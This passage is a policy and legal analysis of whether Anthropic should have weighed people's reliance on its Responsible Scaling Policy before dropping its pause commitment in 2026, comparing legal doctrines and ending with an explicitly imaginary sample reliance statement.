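Most of these routes lead to a decision on whether the company must keep its promise, pay for breaking it or answer for a false statement, but a judge applying the agency duty decides only whether officials considered the people who relied on a policy.

| Route | Who can use it | Proof of reliance | Effect of a reserved right to change | What success brings |
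|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency duty under the APA | People harmed by a rescission | Evidence that people relied, though often not person by person | Reduces the weight of the reliance | A fresh decision, which may be the same |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who acted on the promise | Yes, with a real loss | Often defeats the claim | Usually money to cover the loss |
| False promise to a recruit | The recruit | Yes, and it must be justified | Makes the belief harder to justify | Damages, sometimes doubled |
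| Deception under the FTC Act | The FTC | No | Helps the company only if consumers would notice it | An order to stop, sometimes refunds |
| Securities fraud | Investors who traded the shares | Presumed in an open market | Clear warnings usually protect the company | Money for losses on the shares |
| Delaware's balancing duty | Larger stockholders | No | None, since the duty covers the decision to change | Probably an order to the board |
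| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials | No | The company may change its framework if it publishes its reasons | Fines |
| EU Code and AI Act | The European Commission | No | The new framework must still be state-of-the-art | Fines or restrictions on the model |
| Charitable trust | Attorneys general, sometimes donors | Not as such | Limited, because the purpose binds the charity | Return of assets or conditions on their use |

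## Whether reliance on an AI developer should count in the same way

No court will make an AI developer consider the people who planned around its safety policy, but a developer could choose to do so. Before withdrawing or loosening a commitment, it would assess how people had relied on it, as an agency does, and publish the result, though it could still go ahead with the change.

### The case for weighing it

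Developers ask people to take their policies seriously. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. It wrote that the policy "helps inform the public of our plans and commitments" and helped satisfy its promises at the White House and in Seoul. A company that tells governments its policy fulfils a promise to them should expect them to rely on it. Anthropic also benefited from people's trust, because the policy helped it recruit and influence new laws.

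The policy impressed people because it was more specific than a boast. It named a condition and what the company would do if the condition arose. This weakens a reply Anthropic could make, that every employer boasts and sensible applicants discount what they hear. Habryka makes a similar point in a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the personal post about the change. He imagines a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then a week later uses another clause to amend the policy and shares them all. The comparison is a little unfair, because the messages already existed, whereas nobody had yet built the models that Anthropic had promised to pause. It fits better for someone who had already turned down a job because of the policy.

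People outside the company also have few ways to protect themselves. A lender can write conditions into a loan, but a job candidate can't realistically ask for a clause requiring Anthropic to stop training models, and someone who never uses Claude has no contract with the company. They could have discounted the promise, as Habryka did, but that took some confidence. He says that when he argued that no AI company could realistically keep its models safe from state-backed hackers, Anthropic employees dismissed the idea and people told him to defer to the company's security chief.

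The duty would also place little burden on a developer, which would only have to consider what people say and might learn from it. After the announcement, Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific accounts of reliance he had seen. Anthropic could have asked for such accounts beforehand. Some people who disliked the change would have exaggerated, but the company could have requested dated evidence, such as an offer they had turned down.

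### The case against

An agency can fine a company or deport a person, and Congress attached the APA's duties to that kind of power. Anthropic has no such power, and it answers to customers, staff and shareholders through markets and contracts. This is a good reason for courts not to impose those duties on developers, but a weaker reason for developers to ignore people's plans. One ground for the agency duty is that people deserve a warning before the government punishes them, which doesn't apply to a company that can't punish anyone. The other ground is that people plan around an agency's promises, and they plan around a company's promises in much the same way. The companies that made commitments at the White House also said they would keep them until regulation took over, so they were offering them as a temporary substitute for law.

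Leaving a company doesn't recover what someone has already given up, even though a company that treats its customers badly will lose business. A researcher who left a university post to join Anthropic can resign, but the university has filled the post. People who don't use Claude can't put pressure on the company by leaving, though a dangerous model could harm them too.

Developers may also promise less if withdrawing a promise means extra work and embarrassment. Karnofsky already draws that lesson from the old policy, and now prefers fewer commitments where Anthropic doesn't understand what they could require. But he reached this view without any duty to weigh reliance, and anger over a broken promise is a much bigger deterrent than the few extra paragraphs such a duty would require. Some promises also shouldn't be made. Mowshowitz argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others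 do should say so at the start.

Vagueness is harder to deal with. In the vaping case, the FDA escaped the duty partly because it had hedged its advice, and a developer could escape it too by publishing only goals and intentions. Anthropic has moved somewhat in this direction with its roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not binding. Laws that require developers to publish frameworks limit the problem, but they don't require firm promises about when to stop.

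Another objection is that nobody would check the company's answer. Duke ended DACA without mentioning reliance even though courts could review her decision, and a company that faces no such review could simply write that it had "carefully considered" everyone. Anthropic has a partial remedy, because it promised in version 3.0 of its policy to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The same reviewer could check whether the company had asked people about their reliance and whether its published account matched their replies. Like a judge in arbitrary-and-capricious review, the reviewer wouldn't need to decide whether the change was wise. But the reviewer couldn't send a decision back, so the company would face a weaker check than an agency does.

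Weighing reliance could protect bad commitments. Karnofsky thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's safety work every day and wishes the company had replaced it much sooner. He wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening is bad. A duty to consider reliance allows this, because reliance on a bad commitment may justify giving people more time to adjust but doesn't justify keeping the commitment.

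But the duty would need an exception for emergencies. A business that has built its products around regular new Claude models has also relied on Anthropic, and a pause would disrupt its plans. If Anthropic discovered a serious danger, it shouldn't have to survey its customers before pausing. Agencies can skip some procedures in an emergency, and a developer urgently tightening its safeguards should likewise be able to assess reliance afterward.

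These replies support a rule that a developer adopts for itself more strongly than one that a court enforces. The February 2026 revision shows what such a rule would involve.

### What Anthropic changed

A reliance assessment starts with whether there was a change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Anthropic was more direct in the new policy, writing that the approach "represents a change" and that it had previously committed to reducing its own models' risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

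That sentence weakens one of the company's best defenses. Anthropic could argue that the promise was always conditional, since the escape clause let it relax its safeguards if a competitor proceeded without them. Williams and Freund agree that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. But the clause applied only if the competitor's conduct posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic's own contribution to that risk would be small. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Pausing was the default, with an exception for competition, which is how the company itself described the old commitment in 2026.

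The change was also narrower than many headlines suggested. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, so customers and members of the public who had relied on them lost nothing. The assessment therefore covers only plans that depended on Anthropic stopping at a later threshold.

### What people could reasonably expect

Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, and Napolitano had stated in her memorandum that DACA conferred no rights. Both statements reduce the weight of people's reliance without eliminating it, and the size of the reduction depends on what kind of revision people could foresee.

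The critic aysja wrote that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he would have expected such an early policy to change almost beyond recognition. Both expectations are understandable, but the published text supports aysja's. In version 2.2 of the policy, published in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed the safeguards it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had begun pushing for the new policy three months earlier.

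Version 2.2 was a narrow amendment, and whoever drafted it probably carried that sentence over from an earlier version. Still, for nine months, people outside the company read that the safeguards were achievable, while staff could follow a discussion about replacing them.

Anthropic's conduct also encouraged reliance. In May 2025 it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from its newest model was low, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards even though it had no proof that the risk was high. Observers had reason to conclude that the company followed its policy even when that was burdensome. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's price had fallen to almost zero.

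Thomas, however, says that he had been fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause unlikely, and that the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". People who knew him, or who read those versions closely, had some warning.

What people could reasonably expect therefore depends on when they acted. Until October 2024 they had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause in anything short of an emergency. After that they should have known that it might change its mind if competitors were careless, though they could expect it to say so and to lobby for regulation. Nobody could reasonably expect the promise to last for a whole career.

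### Employees

Employees have the strongest claim. A researcher might, for example, have turned down a permanent university post in early 2024 because a recruiter described the pause commitment. The researcher made that choice before Anthropic widened the escape clause, can no longer take the post, and still has the offer letter as evidence. Such a definite choice, based on a definite promise, deserves substantial weight.

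A fair assessment would also count what the researcher gained. Anthropic's stock has risen so much that an early employee has probably gained more in shares than they lost in salary or job security. The shares don't compensate a researcher who objects to helping build systems they would not have worked on without a promise to stop. Vester would probably exclude that loss, because he limits reliance to money and property. But Roberts listed the challengers' claims about DACA recipients' careers and families among those DHS might need to consider, and a company that recruits people by appealing to their conscience should count this kind of loss too.

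Later recruits knew about the wider escape clause, which weakens their claim. But someone who joined in November 2025 could read the discussion of version 3.0 only after arriving, and the recruiter may already have seen the drafts. If so, Anthropic should give the recruit's reliance more weight than the published text alone would suggest, because the company knew about the likely change and the candidate didn't.

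Some senior employees had told outsiders that the policy was firm. Habryka points out that several of them helped write it and probably took part in changing it. They were more like the official who makes a promise than the person who relies on it.

### Governments

The British and South Korean governments have the most specific claim in this group, because of the promises Anthropic made in Seoul. When Anthropic removed the pause commitment, it left them with less than they had before, but they don't appear to have given anything up in return for the promises. The companies in Seoul had also kept the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, which Anthropic did.

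Lawmakers elsewhere may have held back because developers seemed to be restraining themselves. Habryka thinks AI safety advocates were wrong to put most of their effort into promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will stop". He would have preferred that they push for laws with immediate effects, and he mentions SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Karnofsky replies that he has seen roughly no political appetite for slowing AI down directly. If he is right, governments gave up little by holding back, because they would not have passed stricter laws anyway.

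SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, lets developers decide most of what the frameworks contain. Legislators may have thought that was enough because the leading companies' frameworks looked demanding. A legislator who could show that this was why the bill contained no duty to pause would have a serious reliance claim.

Even so, a government's reliance deserves less weight than an employee's, because a government can still act. California can amend its law, but the researcher can't get the university post back. Anthropic could help governments most by warning them clearly not to count on it to stop.

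### Customers

A customer's reliance claim would rest on having chosen Claude over another supplier's model because of the pause commitment, and no customer has come forward to say it did. Most businesses care whether a model works, what it costs and whether it is safe to use today, and Anthropic didn't weaken its existing protections.

Large customers can also protect themselves by contract. KPMG, which is making Claude available to more than 276,000 staff, is well placed to ask for a clause about safety policy. A small hospital has less bargaining power, but it can usually change suppliers when its contract ends. Its loss would be the cost of switching early, plus whatever it spent fitting Claude into its systems. Unless a customer can produce a purchasing record that mentions the commitment, its reliance on the commitment deserves little weight.

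### The public and outside researchers

Members of the public resemble regulatory beneficiaries, because they would have gained from a promise that restrained someone else. Few of them acted on the promise, so they have the weakest reliance claim of the four groups.

They may still have the most at stake. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. That danger would be just as serious if nobody had ever heard of the promise. Anthropic should weigh it when deciding whether the new policy is a good one, just as lost tax revenue was a cost of ending DACA but mostly not a reliance interest. If Anthropic also counted it as reliance, it would count the same danger twice.

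Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities are the exception, because some of them chose that work believing that a worrying result would make a company stop. Habryka estimates that around 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety shifted toward plans of this kind. Karnofsky thinks this overstates the shift, since people were working on such tests before anyone proposed promises to pause, and the tests have other uses.

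Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR, says that its broad aim has always been to work out how dangerous AI systems are, although she may once have put more emphasis on companies' commitments. Habryka accepts that people who joined such organizations had a reasonable fallback if the promises failed. These people did rely on the promises, but most of their work has kept its value.

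Habryka also says that some leaders and researchers in AI safety chose the wrong strategy because they believed Anthropic could protect its models from China. Another commenter, who had discussed the same security problem with funders and policy researchers, doubted this because he couldn't remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he meant people with no background in computer security. They may well have been misled, but he doesn't name them or say what they would have done instead. An official would therefore want to hear from them directly.

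### Weighing the reasons

Anthropic had strong reasons for the change, and Habryka, one of its sharpest critics, agrees that the old policy was unworkable. But not all of those reasons justify making the change so quickly. The company's fear of falling behind careless competitors supports changing the policy, but by its own account that had not yet happened, so the fear doesn't explain why the change had to take effect at once.

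Karnofsky's argument about daily distortion is more urgent. If staff spend months on security plans that no one expects to complete, or feel pressure to conclude that a model is safe, every extra week under the policy does harm. He doesn't say how much, but he was in a good position to judge, having advised on the policy since about a year after its adoption.

The evidence on security fits the change less well. RAND had found only that the highest of its five security levels was out of reach. At the most advanced threshold in version 2.2, Anthropic required protection against theft by state-level attackers, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's fourth level. Anthropic had expected it might need something higher, and Karnofsky doubts that the company could have reached even the version 2.2 standard in time without something close to a pause. But the company didn't make that argument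 in its announcement, and the RAND finding alone doesn't show that the fourth level was out of reach.

Together, these reasons outweigh the reliance, including the employees'. Anthropic could not sensibly have kept a policy it thought harmful, perhaps for years, just because the policy had led some of its staff to join. But the employees' claims did justify ending the policy more carefully.

### Notice and other ways to soften the loss

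Duke's wind-down gave DACA recipients months to prepare, but Anthropic gave people outside the company no notice, because version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on Anthropic. DACA recipients stood to lose their work permits and protection from deportation on known dates, whereas nobody lost a safeguard on February 24. The old promise would have mattered only when Anthropic had a model that needed protections it couldn't provide, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that within two years. But this also means that giving notice would have been a small burden. Karnofsky had been working toward the change for a year, and sixty more days would have made that about a sixth longer.

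Anthropic staff had already seen drafts of the policy, and Karnofsky had received private feedback on previews. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the final version only "very recently" before the announcement. The company therefore could not have announced a decision much earlier, but it could have published a proposal.

Notice mainly helps people who still have a decision to make. A candidate with an offer from Anthropic could have reconsidered it, a customer could have taken the change into account before renewing, and a donor could have delayed a grant to an organization that tests models. People who had already acted needed something other than notice.

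| Group | Weight of the reliance | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who joined before October 2024 | Substantial | A confidential way to explain what they gave up, and help with leaving or changing teams |
| Later employees and candidates | Moderate, and more if recruiters knew of the drafts | Notice before they accepted an offer |
| Governments | Light, unless they can show they dropped or softened a measure | A direct warning not to count on a pause |
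| Customers | Light, unless their records mention the commitment | A right to end the contract early |
| Outside researchers and their donors | Light to moderate | Notice, and a public statement whenever a model crosses an old threshold |
| The rest of the public | Very light as reliance, though their safety matters greatly to the decision itself | A clear explanation |

Anthropic could easily have warned governments, because Karnofsky had already written the warning. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he endorses the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies", though a commenter complained that he had buried it two-thirds of the way through a very long post. Anthropic said in its announcement that government action was necessary, but it didn't tell lawmakers that it had withdrawn a promise they might have relied on.

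Anthropic softened the change for researchers, though it didn't present this as a response to reliance. It promised to say in each Risk Report whether it believed its models had crossed the thresholds in its new recommendations for the industry, and whether its safeguards met those recommendations. A worrying test result can therefore still lead to a public admission, even if it doesn't lead to a pause.

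Anthropic could also have kept the old promise for a while. Karnofsky considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until the company needed the escape clause, and he concedes that this would not have been obviously wrong. He rejected it mainly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and he also worried about how a last-minute change would look to other developers. A fixed end date would have addressed most of these concerns. Anthropic could have said in February that the pause commitment would lapse on August 1 and that staff should start following the new roadmap immediately. If a model had crossed a threshold before then, the company would have had to pause for a few months at most or invoke the escape clause openly.

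Williams and Freund suggest additions that would have preserved some of what people had relied on. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. Either would have given an employee who joined because of the old promise a firmer commitment than a list of goals.

### What an agency would have had to write

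Anthropic explained itself better than Duke did, and in some respects better than the Labor Department did in the car dealers' case, but an agency would still have had to say more.

| What a court would look for | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the change | A plain statement in the policy, though the changelog entry says only that the new version is "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement |
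| Good reasons | Several, at length |
| An explanation of findings that contradict earlier ones | A partial one on security |
| Obvious alternatives | One, which was to define the later safety levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet |
| Serious reliance | Nothing |
| Reasons for each significant thing it dropped | Not for all of them |

In 2025, Anthropic called its required safeguards achievable, but in 2026 it warned that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. RAND published its report in 2024, before both statements. Under *Fox Television*, an agency that changed its position this way would have had to say what it had learned in between.

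Anthropic also dropped some parts of the policy without giving reasons. Williams and Freund note that the company removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect them to cause a catastrophe. That may be right, but a court would not accept a reason that outsiders had guessed.

Karnofsky's post fills several of the gaps. It discusses alternatives that the company's announcement leaves out, and he later replied to aysja about reliance. But he wrote that the post was his own account and that the announcement gave the leadership's. If Anthropic were an agency, a judge would not treat a staff member's personal explanation as the agency's own, however good it was, since the Supreme Court refused to consider even a Cabinet secretary's later reasons for ending DACA.

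However, if the old policy had been non-binding guidance, an agency could probably have withdrawn it on the day of the announcement, without giving advance notice or taking comments. It would then have had to find out for itself who had relied on the policy. For Anthropic, that would have meant asking recruiters what they had told candidates, searching customer contracts for references to the policy, and writing to the governments it had made promises to.

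### A reliance statement

A developer could put the results of this work on a single page. The example below is for an imaginary company ending its pause commitment, and all the dates, figures and findings in it are made up.

> On August 1 we will end our promise to stop training or releasing models when the safeguards they need are not ready. Until then the promise stands. We are keeping every safeguard that protects our current models. We made the promise publicly in 2024, and some people planned around it. In March we asked our staff, job candidates, business customers, outside researchers and the governments we work with what they had done because of it, and 61 replied. Fourteen employees had turned down other jobs, and nine of them showed us the offers. Two customers had cited the promise when they chose us. No government told us that it had dropped a law, but lawmakers should not count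 on us to pause. We gave most weight to employees who joined before we warned that the promise might depend on our competitors. We are ending it anyway, because we can't build the required security in time and we think that stopping alone would leave less careful companies in the lead. We considered keeping it for another year, but our security team would have spent that year on a plan we don't expect to finish. Anyone with a job offer from us may take until August 1 to decide. Employees who joined because of the promise may move to other work here or leave with six months' pay, and customers who cited it may end their contracts without a fee. If a model crosses one of the old thresholds, we will say so publicly within seven days. An outside reviewer will compare this statement with the replies we received and publish the findings. If we have missed something you did because of our promise,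 please tell us by July 1, and we will answer before the change takes effect.
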